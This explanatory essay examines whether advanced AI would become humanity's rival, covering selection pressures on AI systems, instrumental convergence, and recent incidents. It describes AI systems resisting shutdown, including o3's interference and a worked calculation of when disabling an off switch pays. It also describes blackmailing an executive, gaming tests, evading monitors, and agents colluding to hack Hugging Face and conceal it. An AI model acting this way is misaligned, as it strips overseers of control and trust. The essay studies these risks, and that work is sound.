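Bardi expects machines to mine whatever minerals are left, so people would have to recycle the remains of their own civilisation, probably with simpler technology and a smaller population. People would keep the temperate and polar regions and perhaps trade a little with the machines. They would coexist with the machines but would no longer be the dominant species.

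The machines would also have to get to space first. Bardi says that people and AI compete for land now, but calls this temporary. The rockets, panels and chips for the move would come from mines and factories on Earth, which need energy. Expanding in orbit would become cheaper only once launching and maintaining a panel there cost less than building the ten or fifteen panels on the ground that would produce as much electricity. Until then, a company that wanted more power would have good reason to build on the ground, in places such as Texas.

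## Whether natural selection would make machines selfish

Premise 4 is that advanced machines would act as rivals of humans. The comparison with gorillas assumes this, and Lo and Zhao's model assumes that some AI activity would shrink the human population.

One argument for premise 4 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Another is that natural selection, which has produced many animals that fight, cheat and hoard, might produce machines that do the same, even if every designer wanted them to be harmless. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued instead that machines would not seek dominance, because people want it as a result of evolution and machines will not have evolved. Their argument holds only if AI systems are not subject to natural selection.

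### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Heredity: new members resemble the ones they came from.
3. Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

None of the conditions requires genes or even life. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three. He expects many different systems rather than a single dominant one, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them, and because a group of varied models usually makes fewer mistakes than one model. Heredity, which he calls "retention", doesn't require parents. Developers adapt existing models, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse the designs, data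 and methods that worked last time. Systems also differ in fitness, since people already buy, keep and imitate some more than others.

Hendrycks uses web browsers to show that natural selection can happen outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and more reliable rivals, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. But in thirty years of this kind of evolution, browsers have mainly become better at displaying web pages. If the three conditions are met, some traits will spread, but the conditions don't determine which ones.

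Hendrycks also cites an equation that George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average amount of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

average w × change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is the number of copies it leaves. The first term on the right, a covariance, is selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change during copying, weighted by the number of copies. In animals, this change comes mostly from random mutation, and its average effect is usually small. In AI, it includes everything engineers do to a system between one version and the next, so it can be very large. Much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics is about which term matters more.

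### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, even if it doesn't intend this. His examples include the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon become rare.

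This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, and the same standard would cover a tractor that replaced a farm horse. Premise 4 requires a narrower kind of selfishness, such as deceiving people, resisting being switched off or acquiring resources that people don't want the system to have. From here on, "selfish" has that narrower meaning.

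Hendrycks gives reasons to expect selfishness of this kind. If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices. Other companies may then copy the rival. A system that is deeply embedded in a company's daily work is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use. Where people can't check an answer, a system that merely seems right can do as well as one that is right.

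Competition between companies and between countries strengthens this selection. A company that has a person check every decision spends more and moves more slowly than one that doesn't. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks start to look wasteful. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that keep such checks to be outcompeted by those that drop them, until AI systems make important decisions with very little oversight.

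He draws on the history of AI for evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs learn from data, and even their developers don't fully understand how they work. So developers did trade a valuable safety property for better performance. But the newer systems spread because they were more useful, and a system can be hard to inspect without being selfish.

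### How fast a selfish variant would spread

Suppose that 1% of AI systems are selfish, and that each leaves 5% more copies per generation than an ordinary system does. The ratio of selfish to ordinary systems starts at 1 to 99 and is 1.05 times larger in each generation. The selfish systems make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1 to 1:

1.05ⁿ = 99

n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

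After another 94 generations, they make up 99%. How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. If it is a new model every six months, the first 94 generations take 47 years. If agents copy themselves every hour, they take less than four days. (A single new selfish system would probably not get that far. With a 5% advantage, its descendants have only about a one in ten chance of surviving the bad luck of the early generations, by a standard result in population genetics.)

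Now suppose that people find and remove a share c of the selfish copies in each generation. The selfish systems decline if

1.05 × (1 − c) < 1, or c > 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 4.8%

So people need only modest control to overcome a modest advantage. If the advantage were 50%, they would have to remove a third of the copies.

The 4.8% figure holds only if people never remove an ordinary system by mistake. If they remove 10% of the selfish systems but also 6% of the ordinary ones, the selfish share still grows slowly, because the number of selfish systems is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 and the number of ordinary ones by 0.94. The outcome depends on how well people can tell the two apart, which is why both sides of this debate spend so much time on deception.

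### Why altruism might not extend to people

Natural selection also produces altruism. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations of such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would not lead machines to help people.

Reciprocity means helping others who will repay the favour or at least hear that you are helpful. It works only while people have something to offer. Hendrycks notes that people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and he thinks far more capable machines would have as little reason to cooperate with people.

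Kin selection favours help between relatives. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if r × b > c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is how much the help increases the recipient's reproduction, and c is how much it reduces the helper's. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for helping siblings spreads if b is more than twice c. Relatedness is effectively zero between a machine and a person but would be 1 between two identical copies of one model, so kin selection would favour copies that help each other.

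Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but a group of machines would gain from including people only if the people contributed something. Hendrycks also considers whether machines might reason their way to morality. That would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for people, and machines that know them act on them. He isn't confident of any of these. A machine trying to maximise happiness, for example, might decide that people take up too much room.

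None of this explains why dogs are so friendly to people, since dogs are not our relatives and many do no useful work. People made them friendly by feeding, keeping and breeding the friendly ones for thousands of years. Hendrycks discusses something similar as a remedy. He thinks well-designed incentives, a kind of artificial conscience and better institutions could counteract natural selection. His critics think people are already breeding AI systems as they bred dogs.

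### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions are minimal and that processes which meet them can have little else in common. They use a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately individuals are copied, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Animals that evolve in the wild are typical Darwinian populations, while most computer viruses are marginal ones because some spread faster than others but they don't mutate.

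Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also far from the typical case of natural selection. Engineers often make large planned changes, whereas evolution in the wild mostly involves small random ones. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people have some understanding of what a change will do before they make it.

The worked example shows how much deliberate changes can matter. Suppose people don't delete any selfish systems but retrain 3% of them into ordinary ones in each generation. The selfish systems spread at first, because 1.05 × 0.97 is slightly more than 1. They level off at about 37% of the population, because as they become more common they compete more with each other and their advantage over the average system shrinks. If people retrain 5%, the selfish systems die out.

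Some departures from typical Darwinian evolution are not reassuring, though. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks points out that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from quite different lineages, without needing the right mutation to arise in their own. An AI system might likewise find and incorporate code that helps it survive. By Boudry and Friederich's criteria, gene swapping makes bacteria less typically Darwinian, but it also makes them harder to kill. Planning also protects people only while they are the ones doing it, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that self-improving AI systems might take over that role.

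Their preferred model for AI is domestication. According to an article on Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. People usually put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't let it breed. House cats, most of which roam freely, are only partly domesticated. Animals that escape and regain control of their own breeding are feral.

Domestication can be fiercely competitive. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms, in which only the tamest foxes in each generation could breed. By the tenth generation, almost a fifth of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked people's hands. Most foxes never bred, and those that did were the least aggressive. Boudry and Friederich therefore reject the inference from competition to selfishness. If customers, companies and regulators want obedient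 AI, fierce competition between developers may make AI very obedient.

They compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, two other industries with dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become far safer over the decades. But everyone hears about a plane crash, and the airline loses passengers. Competition would be much less likely to remove a fault that nobody notices for years.

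Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI systems were not domesticated but went feral, meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision, selection would favour the ones that resisted being reprogrammed or switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this a grave danger to human societies.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that this danger may be close. In what they call evolvable AI, evolution could change a system's components, learning rules and deployment conditions, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.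 This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

They think AI could become dangerous before it matched human intelligence, as their rabies example was meant to show. They therefore consider the ability to evolve greater complexity a more important threshold. Evolvable AI could also change much faster than animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

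Experiments in digital evolution support part of this argument. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Shorter programs soon appeared that had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. Some later programs resisted these parasites, and others exploited them. Ray did not design any of these strategies, which evolved in programs too simple to be called intelligent.

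Selection can also go wrong when people breed programs for a purpose, rather than letting them evolve in an ecosystem safely confined to a computer, as in Tierra. *The artificial life lesson* (adaptivesoftware, 2026) describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, because the test checked only that nothing was out of order. In another experiment, the test compared a program's output with the right answer stored in a file, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file.

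The computer scientist Charles Ofria had a similar experience with Avida, another virtual world. He wanted to get rid of mutations that made his digital organisms copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the ones that had sped up. The organisms soon evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying there, which let them pass. When Ofria made the two environments look alike, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed.

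People can't always separate selection for usefulness from selection for copying. Cicala (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, found that the tasks programs had to solve changed how the programs copied themselves, and that spontaneous copying changed how their problem-solving evolved.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that unless control of evolving AI is perfect, it will select for variants that can get around it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The Avida story is a good example. In the worked example, removing 10% of the selfish systems makes them decline. But suppose that one selfish variant is better at hiding, so that people remove only 2% of its copies. Each generation, it would grow by a factor of 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03, relative to the ordinary systems. It would go from 1% of the population to half in about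 161 generations. Meanwhile, people would see the more obvious cases disappear and might conclude that their method worked.

Still, control can succeed without being perfect. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone at risk, because the virus ran out of people to infect before any strain evolved to evade the vaccine. People need to make every existing variant decline, and to finish before one that is better at evading control appears. This was much easier with smallpox because it changed slowly and infected only humans. With AI systems that could redesign themselves, people might have much less time, which is a good reason for the researchers' main recommendation that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

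### The dispute over how close this is

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that blind evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how near it is. He condensed the essay into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", which PNAS published in July 2026.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents get to produce new versions, so this is still breeding rather than natural selection. He is right about the classification, but breeding can also produce results that people don't want. GenProg, which bred software repairs, "fixed" a sorting program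 by making it return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

Müller and his co-authors also think that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders mostly chose traits like coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control animals. Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and although the computers now play far better than any grandmaster, they are no harder to control than before. This is fair evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. But a chess computer only plays chess and has no information about its owner or its off switch, so it is weak evidence about systems that are good at planning, persuasion and hacking.

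Another of their objections concerns AI models that anyone can download and modify. Nobody controls these models centrally, and different users may select for engagement, the ability to evade filters or use in cyberattacks. Boudry says this is breeding by many breeders, which is how most crops and dogs came about. He adds that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. If a criminal breeds a harmful system, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies. That is a good reason not to count such cases as support for premise 4. It is less reassuring about ferality, because a single careless breeder could let a self-copying system loose.

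In *Reply to Boudry*, which PNAS published alongside the letter, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can fail, because people will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour alone, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that governments should not wait for certainty when some experts think society could collapse.

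In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people may have to select AI by behaviour, but points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. The dogs, however, were not clever enough to behave well only while a breeder was watching. Ofria's organisms did something close to that without any intelligence, because selection produced the behaviour.

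Boudry is more persuasive about precaution. Refusing a technology also has downsides, and he argues that excessive caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But the disagreement has limited practical effect, because he supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

### What markets have selected for so far

Hendrycks expects market competition to favour deceptive systems, while Boudry and Friederich expect it to favour docile ones. There is some evidence on this, mostly from simulations.

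In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. One market charged agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no penalty for wrong answers but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) the agents wrote. At the start, an average agent in either market lost about 210 units a round, enough to go bankrupt after five rounds. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions were rewritten from those of the most profitable survivors.

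After 25 rounds, accuracy in the first market rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Instructions that evolved there included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the agents in the final population descended from a single founder.

Agents that wrote less survived longer, but models make more mistakes when they don't write out their working, so the agents gave wrong answers that nobody had asked for. They couldn't have planned this, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them the payment rules or whether their answers were right. Some of Belyaev's tame foxes also had floppy ears and patchy coats, which may be a similar side effect, although researchers dispute how much of that came from the selection for tameness.

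The researchers also ran populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%. The rise could be due to chance, or the model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to improve them. If it did, this would be an example of the second term in Price's equation benefiting people.

Both sides can cite this experiment. It was a breeder scenario, and selection favoured what the market paid for, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But the market paid for the wrong thing, which produced a population of useless agents. Real customers would quickly notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice bad legal or medical advice for years. Pilgrim and colleagues make the same point about work that nobody can check or bothers to check.

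None of these agents was deceptive, but Pilgrim and colleagues also describe studies in which competition produced harmful behaviour. Zonghao Ying and co-authors let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent what they could do, and won more contracts as a result. Batu El and James Zou found that training agents to win an audience's approval also increased harmful behaviour. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a repeated game about sharing and found that, under the same selection, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those that used GPT-4o.

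Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has led companies to build better tools for making AI do what people want, and that newer models score better on tests of this. When a model behaves deceptively, its developer usually retrains it. This is evidence for domestication, but the scores measure only what testers can detect, so a system that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would score just as well as one that behaved well everywhere.

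Boudry also argues that today's language models can't be deceptive in the biological sense, because a model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He attributes apparent deception to imitation of the human writing that the model learned from. This seems too strong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o based partly on users' ratings of its answers, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers and kept it until early 2026. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had no plan to survive. But OpenAI kept it running longer partly because users had become attached to it, which is one way Hendrycks expects selection to work. The case also supports Boudry, since OpenAI noticed the flattery and removed the update.

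The evidence so far suggests that markets favour docile systems when buyers can check what they are getting, and may favour deceptive ones when buyers can't. But deception alone does not make a system a rival to humans, because a system that deceives its customers may still do nothing to stop its owner from switching it off.

### Self-replication and feral AI

Feral AI would have to copy itself without human help. Müller and colleagues cite two preprints as evidence that this is already possible. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in the other, they broke into computers through security flaws and installed copies of themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has found that newer models can do more of the steps needed to self-replicate, at least in controlled tests.

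Müller and colleagues acknowledge that copying alone would not create an ecosystem. The copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive for many generations while people tried to remove them. They would also need computers to run on. A computer virus takes up almost no space, but the most capable AI models each need several expensive chips, whose owners tend to notice when someone else is using them. Smaller models are less capable, but they can run on ordinary computers and would be much harder to find.

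In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot tell when a system has moved from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem one. They want risk assessments to cover the whole system around a model, including whether it can evolve. The worked example suggests measuring how many copies a system makes without a person's approval, how much the copies differ, and what share of the unwanted copies people find.

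Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, and that they would be very hard to eliminate completely. He doesn't expect this to be the end of the world, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones. Feral systems might also start out fairly tame. A reader who commented on the essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are much less hostile to people than wolves, because they descend from animals that people bred.

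He also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that predators rarely kill all their prey. That is true mainly of species that have lived together for a long time. The brown tree snake on Guam and the chytrid fungus wiped out species that had never encountered anything like them, and both could live on other species when one died out. People have never encountered feral AI either, though they would know it was coming. Feral AI would have reason to spare people as long as it depended on the power stations and chip factories they run.

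## Whether more capable machines would act against people

Premise 4, that advanced machines would act as rivals of humans, could be true even if natural selection had no influence on machines. They would only need some reason to do things that people don't want. The comparison with gorillas doesn't show that they would have one. Critics think the comparison seems convincing because humans are both intelligent and fond of power, so people expect anything intelligent to be fond of power too.

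### The objection from primate motives

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the species analogy. Humans used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, but he thinks that inferring a more intelligent machine would do the same to humans confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't determine the goal. Humans have both the ability to reason and the desire to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. An engineer who builds a reasoning machine doesn't have to give it those desires.

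Zador and LeCun make much the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear ranking, while the males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. The sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain why males fight more, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. According to The Decoder, LeCun later argued that humans would keep control even of machines smarter than they are, pointing out that the cleverest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

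The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a wish for rank, but rank within a group is different from power over another species. Poachers nearly wiped out the black rhino because they wanted its horn. A machine could similarly harm people who stood in the way of its goals, even if it had no wish for rank.

Machines may also acquire primate motives. AI systems didn't evolve, but language models learn from text written by people, who did. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, makes this point in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*. Nobody gives a system the goal of survival, he writes, but self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, and imitation may reinforce them. It is hard to say how strong this effect is. A model can write a convincing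 speech for a tyrant without behaving like one, and developers train models further after they have learned from text.

LeCun still wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity when Forlini interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He blamed the year's incidents with rogue agents on poor design and oversight, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". In Seoul later that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, but his reasons had little to do with motives. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) ("Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction"), he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.

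For the longer term, LeCun wants engineers to build systems that pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares this to making aircraft safe. Safety would then depend on people choosing the right objectives and guardrails. His opponents hold a similar view, but they think making those choices correctly is much harder.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

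Stuart Russell replied to Pinker and LeCun in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He thinks a machine will try to survive and acquire resources even if engineers don't build in those goals, because both are steps towards whatever objective it does have. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, and his best-known example is that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

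Suppose that a company gives a machine a single goal, to design a better battery by the end of the year. If it runs undisturbed, it has a 90% chance of succeeding. There is also a 10% chance that the company will switch it off before then, perhaps to save money. If the machine leaves its off switch alone, its chance of success is:

0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

If it could safely disable the switch, its chance would be 90%. But the company might notice and shut it down at once. If the probability of that is q, the chance of success is:

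(1 − q) × 0.90

Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it is left running, but there is a 10% chance that the company will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 81%. If it tries to disable the switch and fails at its goal only when the company catches it, with probability q, its chance of success is 90% × (1 − q). This is higher than 81% if q is below 10%, so the machine does better by disabling the switch whenever the company is less likely to catch it than to switch it off anyway. The machine also has a reason to get twice as much computing power if that would raise the 90% to 95%.

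The same calculation applies to goals that don't involve batteries. A machine looking for a cure for malaria or calculating digits of pi would also have a reason to stay switched on, even if it didn't fear death or enjoy power.

By the same calculation, the machine should leave the switch alone if the company catches one attempt in five, or, even when nobody is watching, if the machine counts disabling the switch as a failure in itself.

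Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose the battery machine estimates that its design has an 80% chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the company can recognise a harmful design and would switch the machine off before it went ahead, leaving the off switch working has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine therefore does better by letting people stop it. This advantage shrinks if the company often misjudges designs, and it disappears if the machine becomes certain of its own judgement.

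Russell and Pinker both think that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Under what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't stop going to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. The two draw different conclusions from this premise, both of which seem correct. Pinker infers that a very intelligent machine needn't aim for power, and Russell infers that it needn't aim for what is good for people either, so someone has to make sure that it does.

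### Objections to instrumental convergence

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected. He thinks natural selection is a more plausible way for machines to become selfish.

The battery machine, for example, compares every way of reaching its one goal and takes whichever is most likely to work. Real minds often don't work like that. Most people know that more money would help them with nearly everything they care about, yet many don't try hard to get it. A language model can explain why the battery machine might disable its off switch without having any tendency to disable its own.

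This is a good objection to the idea that a drive for power appears automatically at some level of intelligence. It is less convincing for systems that developers train by rewarding them for finishing tasks, because such training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, and that can include getting around obstacles. A system may then learn to take useful steps as well as recognise them. Boudry is right that the argument alone can't settle how far this goes, and experiments are needed to find out.

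Pinker objects that the machines in these scenarios are smart enough to rewire human brains, yet so stupid that they cause havoc by misunderstanding a simple request. In one of his examples, a machine floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He thinks that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't leave it out of an intelligent machine by mistake.

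Russell answers a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He says a machine may understand that its plan causes problems for people and carry on because avoiding those problems isn't one of its goals. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation supports this reply, since knowing what people meant is different from wanting to do it. But the dam example is now less convincing, because current language models usually interpret an instruction about water levels as ruling out drowning anyone, even when nobody says so.

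Wanting resources also doesn't always lead to conflict. The battery machine might get more computing power most easily by doing good work and asking for it, as an engineer would. Female elephants need food and water, and they get them partly by cooperating. Instrumental convergence produces rivals only if machines want more resources than people will willingly give them, or if taking resources is easier than asking for them.

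### Ngo's four premises

Whether machines would want that much depends on how ambitious their goals are. Ngo addresses this in the full argument of *AGI safety from first principles*, which has four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will be misaligned with what people want.
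4. The AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

He expects AIs to become agents with large goals because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour, and a goal learned in a small setting will sometimes grow in scope when the system works in a larger one. He expects the goals to be misaligned because human desires are complicated and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He thinks whether such AIs would gain control depends on how fast development goes, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people constrain them, and how well governments and companies cooperate.

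Ngo is most confident that people will build much more intelligent AIs, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned. He is least confident that they will be agents with long-term, large-scale goals. In each case, he assumes that the earlier premises are true. He gives no figures, but suppose that someone with the same ranking put the premises, in the order of the list, at 90%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The chance that all four are true would be:

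0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 30%

So a person can think each premise more likely than not and still expect the argument to fail.

Ngo is least confident in the premise that AIs would have ambitions. Comparing AIs with humans makes this premise the easiest to overlook, because humans obviously do have ambitions. He acknowledges that his arguments about goals may rely too much on treating AIs like people. He also writes that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence. This concedes a good deal to Pinker and LeCun, because if humans needed both, a machine with only intelligence might never dominate anything.

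The battery example shows why it matters whether a machine's goals are long-term. If the machine has a 10% chance of being switched off each year, a one-year task gives it only a modest reason to disable its switch. If the task takes ten years, its chance of running to the end is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it would gain by disabling the switch unless the company had at least a 65% chance of catching it.

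Developers have made more agent-like systems since Ngo wrote in 2020, because customers will pay for an AI that keeps working on a problem without help. But Ngo's premise requires large-scale goals as well as persistence, and a system can work for a long time on a goal of limited scope. So far, companies have mainly had a commercial reason to develop persistence.

Readers can assess all four of Ngo's premises without comparing humans to gorillas. The comparison gives some support to the claim that misaligned agents would gain control, because humans are the only known case of general intelligence, and that intelligence gave them control over other animals. It provides almost no evidence about agency or misalignment, which depend on how developers train AI systems. It may even mislead people into imagining a rival with human desires.

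Comparing advanced machines to a more powerful species is still useful as an intuition pump, which is how Carlsmith uses it, because people would be right to worry about such a species before they knew what it wanted. Ngo borrows a similar example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land sometime in the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens would be hostile, and still think the landing deserved a lot of preparation.

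Ngo uses the thought experiment about aliens to separate how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously people should take it. But he thinks that if the probability of catastrophe were far below 1%, the argument would probably contain some basic confusion that researchers should clear up first. A thought experiment like this can show that the question deserves attention, but answering it requires evidence about the machines.

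### What current AI systems have done

Some of the most widely reported evidence comes from tests in which researchers put a model in an invented situation. In 2025, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it had finished. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. The same year, Anthropic had models from several developers act as email assistants at a fictional company, and many of them blackmailed an executive who was planning to replace them.

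Staged tests show that a model can behave this way, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Researchers design the tests so that misbehaving is an obvious option, and the model may recognise the test or continue a familiar kind of story. The drop from 79 runs to 7 also suggests that o3 was mostly trying to finish the maths, since the wording of its instructions would presumably have less effect on a system trying to survive.

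A progress report by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives little weight to staged demonstrations of this kind. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most closely studied real incident. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them, which were supposed to work separately, worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, examines why they did it.

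Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how this program worked, rather than at stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". They also went to great lengths to get past a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI's scoring program carried out.

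The incident fits Russell's account better than LeCun's. LeCun is partly right that the agents did what people had asked, since OpenAI had given them the goal of a passing score. But their instructions allowed only one way of getting it, and METR found that they made enormous efforts to get around this restriction. They sought access to other computers and ways to conceal what they had done because these looked useful for passing the test, not because anyone had built in a wish for power.

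Some agents, though, didn't act like machines that want to survive. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, because the results might help the others. One agent decided against such an experiment after estimating that the risk to its own task was greater than the benefit. Nearly all the agents were copies of one of two models, and Hendrycks would expect copies to help each other. But there may be a simpler explanation, since one researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

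According to OpenAI, its agents compromised more of the company's own infrastructure in the days after the attack. Pinker's statement that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab" is therefore no longer quite true. METR didn't investigate those days, so it is less clear what the agents were trying to do then.

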